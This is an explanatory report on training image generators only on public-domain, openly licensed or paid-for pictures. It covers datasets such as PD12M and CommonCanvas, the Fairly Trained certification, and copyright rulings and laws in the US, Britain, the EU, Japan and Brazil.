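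The best reply to the artists' groups is that restricting training to public-domain works would not bring the commissions back. A publisher who illustrates *Dom Casmurro* with a model trained that way still doesn't hire Carlos Issa, who drew the pictures for Carambaia's edition. Illustrators object both to the use of their drawings without permission and to the loss of work. The restriction fully addresses the first objection, but it helps with the second only as far as it makes the models worse or stops them from imitating those illustrators in particular.

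Imitation matters to illustrators because clients pay for their styles. Spawning deliberately left out modern styles. It also removed the names of artists who were alive after 1954 from the captions, because the captioning model sometimes attached a living artist's name to an old picture that resembled the artist's work, and the new model would then have learned to associate that name with the picture's style.

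Consent can't be the only reason to prefer public-domain pictures, since Tenniel never agreed to have his work used for training. But he is dead, so a model can't take commissions from him. People who gave up their rights with CC0 are often still alive, and someone who put a photograph of a beetle on iNaturalist in 2012 probably wasn't thinking of image generators. Still, they agreed to let anyone use the picture for any purpose, and people whose pictures developers took from their websites have agreed to much less.

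OpenAI offered the Lords committee a compromise in which artists could opt out of training. Opting out is hard for illustrators whose pictures also appear on publishers', bookshops' and fans' websites. Many people sent the UK consultation a template response arguing that small creators are the least likely to opt out. OpenAI complained to the same consultation that if owners could opt out at any time, it would have to check its data again before every training run. Opting out probably works best for large owners who publish on their own sites.

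### Known sources and Fairly Trained

A publisher who wants to know where a model's training pictures came from can usually find out very little. Public-domain collections are easier to inspect because their compilers may lawfully store and show the pictures. Spawning keeps its whole collection online, lets anyone search it, and replaces a picture with a similar one if a complaint turns out to be right. Lists such as LAION-5B link to pictures instead of storing them, so pictures disappear or change as websites do, and museums and other hosts pay for the traffic every time a developer downloads them. Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, welcomed Spawning's collection in *PD12M* (2024) as an example of a public data commons.

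Public-domain labels can still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues say they can't guarantee the status of any single picture, and they advise developers to check it for their own country. E. H. Shepard's drawings for *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) have been in the public domain in the United States since 2022, but they are under copyright in Britain until the end of 2046 because Shepard died in 1976. A British developer who relied on an American museum's correct public-domain label could therefore infringe copyright.

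Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies developers who don't use copyrighted work without a licence. Ed Newton-Rex founded it after resigning from Stability AI in 2023 over the company's position that training without permission is fair use. Under the rules in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the training data has to fall into one of four groups:

- data that someone with the necessary rights provided for training under a contract
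- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain everywhere in the world
- data that the developer owns

The third group excludes Shepard's drawings of Winnie-the-Pooh until their copyright has expired in every country. The same rules apply to any outside model that the developer builds into the generator, and to any model that produced synthetic training data. This matters because an image generator usually has several parts. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of a system with a denoising network, a text encoder and an autoencoder (which compresses and expands pictures), each of which may have been trained on different data.

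Fairly Trained's test is so strict that an image generator trained on Spawning's pictures and captions would apparently fail it, even though every picture is free to use. This is because Florence-2, the model that wrote the captions, was trained partly on copyrighted material. When Meyer and colleagues published in October 2024, they knew of no captioning model trained only on public-domain material. They hope to replace the captions eventually.

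A publisher learns less about payment from the certificate. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* explains that the organisation expects fair pay and credit to follow once developers have to ask for consent. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a stock library or record label as consent, without requiring each artist to agree, and acknowledges that creators disagree about whether this is enough. A certified model could therefore be trained on the drawings of an illustrator who signed a broad contract with a library in 2010. Certification also relies on the developer's written submissions, and the developer has to report any later change. It costs $650 in the first year for the smallest companies and $6,500 for those with revenue above $10 million.

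### Three rules that people often confuse

Spawning uses only public-domain and CC0 pictures, while Fairly Trained also accepts openly licensed and paid-for ones. People sometimes describe both as using "copyright-free" data, but the difference decides who gets paid and which companies can compete:

| | Public domain only | Public domain and open licences | Licensed works with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
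| Example | Spawning's collection, 12.4 million pictures | CommonCatalog, 70 million Creative Commons pictures | Freepik's own library, 80 million pictures |
| Small developers | Gain free data on the same terms as large companies | Gain more data, but have to work out how to give credit | Lose, unless somebody sells them affordable licences |
| Large image libraries | Cannot sell training licences or train on their own stock | Cannot sell training licences or train on their own stock | Gain most, as sellers and as developers |
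| Illustrators | Keep their work out of training, but earn nothing from it | Contribute unpaid if they chose an open licence, perhaps without credit | Earn something if a large collection represents them, otherwise probably little |
| Readers | Get free tools that are weak on modern subjects | Get free tools with a wider range | Get a wide range, probably from fewer and dearer tools |

A law requiring developers to train only on public-domain works would stop an illustrator from selling her own drawings for training, even if she wanted to. The rule makes more sense as a developer's choice or a promise to customers, which is how Spawning uses it.

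Open licences give developers several times as many pictures, including many more recent photographs, but nobody has settled how a model can give the credit that most of them require. A developer could publish a list of all 70 million sources, though a photographer might reasonably feel that one line in such a long list is not adequate credit. Some licences also require adaptations to carry the same licence, and if that applied to a generated picture, a publisher could not stop others from copying it. Wikimedia told the UK consultation that developers may use its material but that attribution is a core principle of its licences. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* explains that the company left out pictures under these licences because it was unclear whether an image generator could meet the conditions, and calls leaving them out "good data manners".

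Artists' groups mostly ask for paid licensing, but artists may gain less from it than the libraries. The UK government's assessment found that most reported deals are between large rights holders and large developers. Levendowski's worry about competition also applies to licensing. A company with a social network can train on its users' pictures under the terms they accepted at sign-up, and a rich company can buy data or the firm that owns it, while a newcomer can do neither. The UK government adds that if Britain required developers of foreign models to license all their training data, some might delay their products there or stay away, which would hurt British start-ups that build on those models, and their customers.

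Broad training without permission avoids these costs, which benefits small developers and readers. Illustrators bear most of the loss, because they can neither refuse nor charge. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, opposes expanding copyright to prevent this, arguing that it would hold back innovation and still fail to secure consent, credit or pay for creators. The claim about pay is supported by the small sums that licensing would bring most individuals. The claim about consent is less convincing, since a rule requiring permission lets illustrators refuse even if nobody would have paid them much.

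Spawning has proposed a combination that might suit illustrators better than any of the three rules alone. The base model trains only on free pictures. An illustrator then trains an add-on with her own drawings, sets its price and receives most of the subscription fees. Spawning says that artists will own the result because theirs is the only copyrighted work in the model. That removes other artists' claims, but under the U.S. Copyright Office's view the pictures that subscribers generate may still belong to nobody. Her income would come from access to the add-on, so a publisher could subscribe for a month, make twenty pictures of Capitu in her style, and pay her far less than it would for a commission.

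## What courts and lawmakers have decided about training

A developer who trains only on copyright-free pictures, as Spawning does, avoids a legal dispute that other developers are still fighting. No law in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan or Brazil requires developers to train this way. The benefit varies widely by country. It is small in Japan, but a company that trains a commercial model in Britain has few other lawful options besides buying licences.

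### Why it matters where a picture came from

Training involves copying. The developer downloads a picture, stores it, usually resizes it, and loads it into memory whenever the network trains on it. If the picture is under copyright, this copying generally needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. A public-domain picture has no copyright owner, so a developer who takes a Tenniel drawing from a pirate website doesn't infringe copyright in the drawing.

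How a developer obtained a protected picture can also matter. A developer who wanted Carlos Issa's illustrations for the Carambaia edition of *Dom Casmurro*, for example, might buy the book and scan it, download the pictures from the publisher's website, or use a pirated scan. One US judge has accepted scanning bought books but condemned keeping pirated ones. US judges have said much less about pictures on open websites, where most training pictures come from.

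In the United States, an owner who registered the copyright in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, a car photography company, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its photos. If Evox registered them in time and each counted as a separate work, the normal minimum would come to $75 million.

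A copyright owner who registered too late can recover only their actual losses and the infringer's profits from the work, which would be tiny for one picture among billions. Developers therefore face little financial risk from illustrators who don't register their drawings, but serious risk from companies with large registered catalogues.

### The four fair use factors

In the United States, a developer who trains on protected works without permission usually relies on fair use, and has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors:

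1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character
2. the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
3. how much of the work the defendant used
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value

US judges have applied these factors to AI training in three main cases. *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from June 2025, concern chatbots trained on books. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which an appeals court decided in September 2026, concerns a legal search tool.

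| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strongly for the developer | For the developer | Against the developer |
| Nature of the work | Against the developer | Against the developer | Slightly for the developer |
| Amount used | For the developer, though it copied whole books | For the developer, though it copied whole books | Against the developer |
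| Market effect | For the developer | For the developer, because the authors lacked evidence | Against the developer |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Illustrations are creative works, so the second fair use factor would normally count against the developer of an image generator. That factor rarely decides a case, though, and the outcome usually depends on the first and fourth.

### Bought books and pirated books

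Three authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. According to IP Update, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California, in his order on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), assessed the copies used for training separately from the copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library.

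The judge in the Anthropic case held that the training was highly transformative and fair. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user a copy of their books, and he said that such a claim would be a different case. He also accepted the scanning, reasoning that Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones, according to the summary of the ruling reproduced in *Anthropic AI Decision on Copyright Fair Use* (Sookman, 2025).

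Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. He called pirating books that were otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a developer trains on the copies at once and then deletes them, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). But he said he did not need to decide the case on that ground, because Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding never to train on them again.

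Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria was more lenient. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but he treated the downloading as a step towards training, which he found to be fair use on the evidence before him. He did not yet rule on a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. So if a developer downloads a pirated scan of Issa's drawings, trains on it and deletes it, the outcome may depend on the judge.

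Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion. AP (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Statutory damages for 482,000 books would be about $360 million at the normal minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial.

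The list has far fewer than seven million books, partly because a book qualified only if somebody had registered its copyright in time. An illustrator who never registers her drawings would get nothing from a settlement on similar terms.

The $3,000 compensates for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a training licence should cost. Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement gave it no licence for future training. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling.

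These rulings are only a partial guide for image developers. A developer who downloads a drawing that an illustrator has posted on her own website for anyone to see has neither bought it nor taken it from a pirate. Alsup's reasoning about training would probably favour the developer here. But lists such as LAION-5B also link to copies that other people posted without permission, and a developer usually can't tell which ones those are. Pictures that really are in the public domain avoid this problem, which is probably their clearest legal advantage in the United States.

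### Market dilution

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about competition. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that training would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity it would otherwise take.

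Chhabria thought a model could harm the market for a book by flooding that market with similar works, even if it reproduced none of the book's text. He expected this theory, known as market dilution, to defeat the fair use defence in many cases. Meta won only because the thirteen authors who sued had hardly raised the theory and had no useful evidence for it.

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory a month earlier, in the pre-publication version of the third part of its AI report, which was released in May 2025 and covers training. Judges don't have to follow the report. The Office thinks training for non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the model's output doesn't reproduce the works. It thinks a company goes beyond established fair use if it copies vast numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them, especially if it got the works illegally.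 The Office acknowledged that dilution was new to the courts, and it recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

Illustrators may be better placed than novelists to use the market-dilution theory. Chhabria doubted that generated books would take many sales from famous authors, whose readers want their work in particular, but thought they could crowd out lesser-known ones. A publisher who wants twenty pictures for a new *Dom Casmurro* often sets a budget before choosing an artist, and illustrators already report losing commissions.

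The hard part of a dilution claim is showing that the copying caused the loss. If an illustrator loses ten commissions a year to generated pictures, and would have lost seven of them to a generator trained only on public-domain pictures, then the use of protected pictures accounts for only three. As public-domain models improve, that number shrinks and the dilution claim weakens. But good public-domain models would also make it harder for developers to argue that they needed protected pictures.

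Law360's *IP Notebook* still described competition from AI-generated works as an "unsettled copyright theory" in autumn 2026.

### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*

An important question in the first US appeals ruling on AI training was whether the developer needed to copy. ROSS, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by relevance. They based many of the questions on headnotes, short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's legal database, Westlaw.

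On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the court's opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning on each factor:

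- **Purpose.** ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only inside the training process and never showed them to users. The court replied that both companies used them to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative" at most.
- **Nature.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped ROSS slightly.
- **Amount.** The 2,243 headnotes are about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million. The court still counted this factor against ROSS, because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS had no need to copy any of them.
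- **Market.** ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and advertised it as one.

ROSS could have freely used about ten million court opinions to write its questions, but its contractors used the headnotes because that was easier. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

This reasoning could hurt developers who train on pictures. Spawning's pictures are free online, so an illustrator could argue that a developer took hers because it was easier. The developer could point to the gaps in Spawning's collection, which is a better answer than ROSS had, unless the developer sells a tool for illustrating nineteenth-century novels.

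The first factor depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. If the judge finds that Issa's drawings and a generator sold to publishers both serve to illustrate books, *ROSS* favours Issa. If the judge finds that the generator's purpose is to learn general patterns from pictures in order to make new ones, *Bartz* favours the company.

The Third Circuit noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned only passages that already existed. The trial judge had made the same distinction in 2025, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today", according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

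Lawyers expect the two sides in pending AI cases to argue over the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) warns developers about the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. The ruling binds only courts in the Third Circuit, and most of the big cases against image developers are in California, outside that circuit.

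### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The next important US ruling may come from a case about song lyrics. Music publishers say that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic responds that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

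Anthropic also says that it had no particular need for these lyrics. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) sets out the publishers' argument that this defeats Anthropic's defence. The argument resembles the point about ease in *ROSS*, but it may go too far. A developer who trains on a billion pictures can do without any one of them, so on this argument nobody could ever claim fair use for a very large collection. The developer would say that it needs the collection as a whole.

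At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. She does not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December. Separately, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs in November but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

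### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

No US court has yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use. In the oldest case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California in January 2023. More artists joined later, and they added Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant.

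In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead. The artists argue that the companies infringed by copying pictures for training and that the finished model is itself an infringing copy. In support, they quoted Stability AI's former chief executive, who said that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

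That is a ratio of 50,000 to one, so the remark cannot be literally true of every picture, though the model may have memorised some. Orrick did not decide how the model works, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

If the claim that the model is a copy succeeded, Stability AI would infringe each time it distributed the model. People who download it to run at home, as Mahlow and colleagues did, would be making another copy, though they might have their own fair use defences. A model trained only on public-domain pictures carries no such risk.

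Orrick will hear the arguments for deciding the case without a trial on 17 February 2027. Film studios are also suing Midjourney, so another judge could rule on image generators first. Until one of the judges rules, a US developer who trains only on public-domain pictures gains legal certainty but ends up with a model that can depict less of the modern world.

### Britain and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

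The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the same family of models. During the trial in 2025 it dropped its main claim about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures users generated.

Getty still had a claim under the import rule, which would stop a rival from shipping copied pictures of Capitu to London. It argued that Stability AI's model was itself an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

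In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file can count as an "article" under the import rule. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures, even though Stability AI had trained it on them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some early versions had generated pictures with its watermarks.

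Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the import claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The appeal can't settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty gave up its claim about training.

Since 2014, UK law has allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception, covering commercial training unless the owner opted out, and called it the preferred option. After most respondents to the consultation opposed it, the government announced in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law until it had better evidence.

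A company that wants to train a commercial image generator in Britain therefore needs licences or pictures that are free to use, so a start-up that can't afford licences has little choice but to train on public-domain works. If the company trains the model abroad and then imports it, the source of the pictures currently doesn't affect the import claim. That would change if Getty won on appeal, and a publisher who installed such a model for business might then have to ask what it was trained on.

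### The European Union

In November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a very different conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT repeated almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights and that this was itself a reproduction, even though nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular line. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

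The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. The German court had evidence that the model could reproduce the nine texts, whereas the British judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures. Under the German reasoning, an image generator would contain a copy of any picture or character it had memorised, but not necessarily of every picture in its training data.

EU law has had exceptions for text and data mining since 2019. One allows research organisations and cultural institutions to copy works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of it. The other covers everybody, including commercial developers, on these conditions:

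1. The developer must have lawful access to the work.
2. The owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For works on the web, the reservation has to be in an appropriate form, such as one that a machine can read.
3. The developer may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.

The best-known case on these exceptions concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which a stock agency had published under terms that forbade automated downloading. LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded the photograph to check that it matched its description, then listed the link in the collection LAION-5B. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered LAION.

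The appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and held that the general exception applied too, because in 2021 software could not reliably read a reservation written in ordinary English. It allowed a further appeal. The case concerned only making the list, so it does not settle whether the exceptions cover everything a developer does in training. A reservation in plain language may be good enough today, since language models can read one easily.

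Developers who train on public-domain pictures can skip these checks, because nobody holds rights in the pictures to reserve. Under EU law, a museum's faithful photograph of a public-domain painting or drawing also gets no new copyright unless the photograph is itself original. The EU doesn't require developers to train on public-domain works, but the advantage of doing so grows as more copyright owners opt out.

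The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, even if they train the model outside the EU, and to publish a summary of their training data. The official template calls for the names of the main public datasets and a list of the most heavily used web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. An illustrator could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped a bookshop's site, but not whether it had taken her drawings.

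These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If Stable Diffusion XL counts as a general-purpose model and is still on the EU market then, Stability AI will have to describe the training dataset that it has never listed. Developers of public-domain models must also publish a summary, but theirs is easier to write and gives copyright owners few grounds to sue.

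An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to, and the court has not ruled on AI training.

### Japan

Japan has one of the broadest copyright exceptions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work, including commercially, if the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article names data analysis as an example. The law does not require owners' consent or give them a general right to opt out, but the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests.

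Restricting training data to public-domain pictures makes little difference to liability for a developer who trains a general image model in Japan. It matters more when someone trains the model further on a small set of pictures by one artist. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explains in its 2024 guidance that the copyright exception for training does not cover training that also aims to reproduce the creative expression in those pictures, although copying only the style is allowed.

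Suppose a Tokyo publisher trains an add-on on forty drawings by a living illustrator so that its pictures of Capitu will share her way of drawing faces. If the publisher wants only a similar mood, Japan's exception may cover the training. If it wants to reproduce the faces she drew, it needs her permission. This distinction wouldn't matter if the forty drawings were by Tenniel, because his work is in the public domain.

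The agency also advises against knowingly collecting training data from pirate sites. Doing so doesn't automatically rule out the exception, but it makes the developer more likely to be held responsible if the model later produces infringing pictures.

### Brazil

Brazil's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining. It requires the author's prior permission to reproduce a work or store it on a computer. A developer could point to a clause that allows people to reproduce whole works of visual art inside a new work, as long as the reproduction is not the new work's main aim and does not harm the owner. But the clause is from 1998, and it is hard to argue that a model's weights are a new work that reproduces millions of pictures. Based on the statute's text, a developer who trains in Brazil is safest using public-domain or licensed pictures.

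Under the Senate's version of Brazil's pending AI bill, No. 2338, research institutions, journalists, museums, archives, libraries and schools could mine works they have lawful access to, as long as they had no commercial purpose. Commercial developers would have to disclose which protected works they used and pay the owners, who could also refuse to allow the use. The payment would depend partly on the developer's size and its effect on competition.

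Under these rules, any company selling an image generator in Brazil would benefit from training on public-domain works, because it would owe nothing for Machado's text or for nineteenth-century engravings of Rio. Carlos Issa could charge for the use of his drawings in training or keep them out of the training data. Mahlow and colleagues would owe him nothing, because they only ran a model that somebody else had trained, and the duty to pay would fall on the developer.

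## How image models trained on public-domain or open images are built, and how good they are

A publisher gains little from a legally safe image generator if its pictures are too poor to print. OpenAI has claimed that nobody could build leading language models without copyrighted works, and people often make the same argument about image models. Since about 2023, researchers and small companies have tested this argument by training generators only on free or licensed images.

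### CommonCanvas

The best-documented test is CommonCanvas, a family of generators that researchers at Cornell University and the AI company Databricks built in 2023 and described at a conference in 2024. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences could match Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022 and trained on pictures scraped from the web.

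The group started from a list of 100 million photographs and other files that Flickr users had posted under Creative Commons licences. The copies that came with the list were too small, so the group downloaded the pictures from Flickr at full size. It dropped those whose licences forbid adaptations, because nobody has settled whether training a model on a picture counts as adapting it. That left 67.0 million pictures, of which 26.2 million are also licensed for commercial use.

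An image generator trains on captioned pictures, but only about 31% of the pictures came with any text, often just a title or a web address. The group therefore had BLIP-2, an existing AI model, describe every picture. BLIP-2 passes a picture through an image-recognition network and converts the result into a prompt for a language model, which writes a sentence. Captioning the whole collection took about 1,120 hours of computing on a single data-centre chip.

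Gokaslan and colleagues call this method "telephoning", after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as players pass it on. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears, so the new model learned about cartoon dogs rather than Snoopy. Losing such details helps keep famous characters out of the model, but it also removes names, places and dates that an illustrator might want to use in a prompt.

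#### Whether 70 million pictures are enough

The collection was still under 3% of the size of LAION-2B, the scraped list behind Stable Diffusion 2. To find out how much that mattered, the group trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random samples of LAION containing 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million pictures. One of its measures was the Fréchet Inception Distance:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

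A recognition network turns each picture into a list of features. The symbols $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the average and spread of those features across a set of real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same for the generated pictures. A lower score means the two sets look more alike. The scores hardly changed between 1.1 billion training pictures and 10 million, and became clearly worse only at 1 million.

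This is good evidence that a generator of that size doesn't need a billion pictures for general image quality, but weaker evidence about the range of things it can draw. The reference photographs show everyday scenes, so a model that has never seen a corgi would score almost as well on this measure. A random 10 million pictures from the web also cover far more subjects than 10 million from museums. Gokaslan and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2's network, with about 865 million weights, was too small to benefit from more data, so a larger one might have benefited.

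#### What human raters preferred

The group then showed people a prompt with two pictures in random order, one from Stable Diffusion 2 and one from CommonCanvas, and asked which they preferred:

| CommonCanvas version | Network | Training pictures | How often raters preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial licences only | Same design as Stable Diffusion 2 | 26.2 million | 37% |
| Small, non-commercial licences included | Same design as Stable Diffusion 2 | 67.0 million | 38% |
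| Large, non-commercial licences included | Same design as Stable Diffusion XL, 2.6 billion weights | 67.0 million | No significant difference |

Gokaslan and colleagues describe the small models as "slightly less preferred", but raters chose Stable Diffusion 2 over them about five times out of eight. Training on more than twice as many pictures made almost no difference. A larger network did tie with Stable Diffusion 2, but it has 2.6 billion weights, three times as many.

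The tie is also less exact than the group's phrase "statistically equivalent" suggests. The results chart gives 437 for the large model, which appears to be the number of comparisons. If so, the margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points either way, and a model that people preferred only 46% of the time could easily be judged equal.

A publisher would want a large model trained only on pictures that allow commercial use. The group released one, but the human comparison didn't include it. Its page, *CommonCanvas XL C*, warns that the models do worse on faces, general photography and paintings, which matters because book illustrations are usually paintings or drawings with faces. The tests behind that warning may exaggerate the problem because they used web captions, like those Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on. Jordan Meyer of Spawning also found that CommonCanvas's paintings lacked detail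 and its photographs could look "washy".

### How far generators have moved since then

Matching Stable Diffusion 2 was a respectable result in 2023, but it is a low standard now. Stable Diffusion 2 could rarely spell a word. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews AI tools, asked Qwen-Image, an open model with 20 billion weights, for a picture of a raccoon holding a sign it had written. The handwriting was neat and legible, with a heart in place of one letter. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three later models, FLUX.3, Kandinsky 6 and Fibo 2.0, in a single October 2026 software update.

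Size accounts for only part of this progress. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran more than 300 controlled experiments at Princeton University to find which design and data choices matter most. They then trained a model with 3 billion weights, about as many as the largest CommonCanvas. It was competitive with leading models on five benchmarks and beat the best earlier model with fully public code and data by an average of 29.5 percentage points.

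Zeng and colleagues used only datasets that anyone can download, but the owners of the pictures didn't necessarily agree to this use. Their result doesn't prove that a model trained only on public-domain or openly licensed pictures could do as well, but it makes this more plausible, because their code is public and a developer with rights-cleared pictures can use the same method. Some of the improvement may depend on pictures that a public-domain collection lacks. Two of the five benchmarks measure how well a model renders text in pictures, which few novels need, though an illustrator of *Dom Casmurro* might want legible names on Capitu's garden wall.

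No published test appears to compare a rights-cleared model directly with the leading generators of late 2026. Most of what is known about the gap in quality comes from the makers of rights-cleared models, who tend to acknowledge it but rarely measure it.

### Public Domain 12M

CommonCanvas learned from pictures that mostly require credit. Spawning avoided that requirement by accepting only public-domain and CC0 pictures for Public Domain 12M. Meyer and colleagues explain how the company reduced a pool of about 38 million pictures to 12.4 million:

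1. **Rights.** On Wikimedia Commons, Spawning removed pictures with tags that suggested another licence, AI generation or restrictions other than copyright. It waited two weeks before copying new uploads, so that volunteers had time to catch bad ones.
2. **Opt-outs.** It compared the pictures' web addresses with about 2 billion on its own list of works whose owners object to AI training, and found no matches. In CC3M, an older scraped collection, 25.4% of the addresses were on the list.
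3. **Pages of text.** A model flagged 8.7 million scans that showed only writing.
4. **Size.** Spawning excluded pictures less than 256 pixels across on their shorter side.
5. **Duplicates.** A network turned each picture into a list of numbers, $a$, and the program linked two pictures if $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert}$ was below 0.1. Spawning kept one picture from each linked group, preferably the copy from a museum or library.
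6. **Appearance.** Another model, trained on human ratings, scored the pictures, and Spawning dropped the lower half.

The final step may have removed some book illustrations from the collection. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* explains that the scores reflect modern taste and tend to be lower for museum photographs that show rulers, mats and labels. A small wood engraving on a yellowed page probably scores lower than an oil landscape. Developers who want such pictures can still search for them in the larger pool.

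When somebody flags a problem with a picture, the website hides it until it is reviewed. Replacements come from about 25 million other pictures. Each picture has a log of changes. Users may also upload their own work under CC0 to fill gaps, according to Spawning's *it takes a village to raise a dataset*. Open Future called the information about where the pictures came from "exemplary".

This system depends on people looking at the pictures, and Spawning's staff checked just over 0.1% of the collection by hand, or somewhat more than 12,000 pictures. If somebody later finds an infringing drawing, Spawning can remove it from the collection, but a model already trained on it won't change unless its developer retrains it.

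### What became of Public Diffusion

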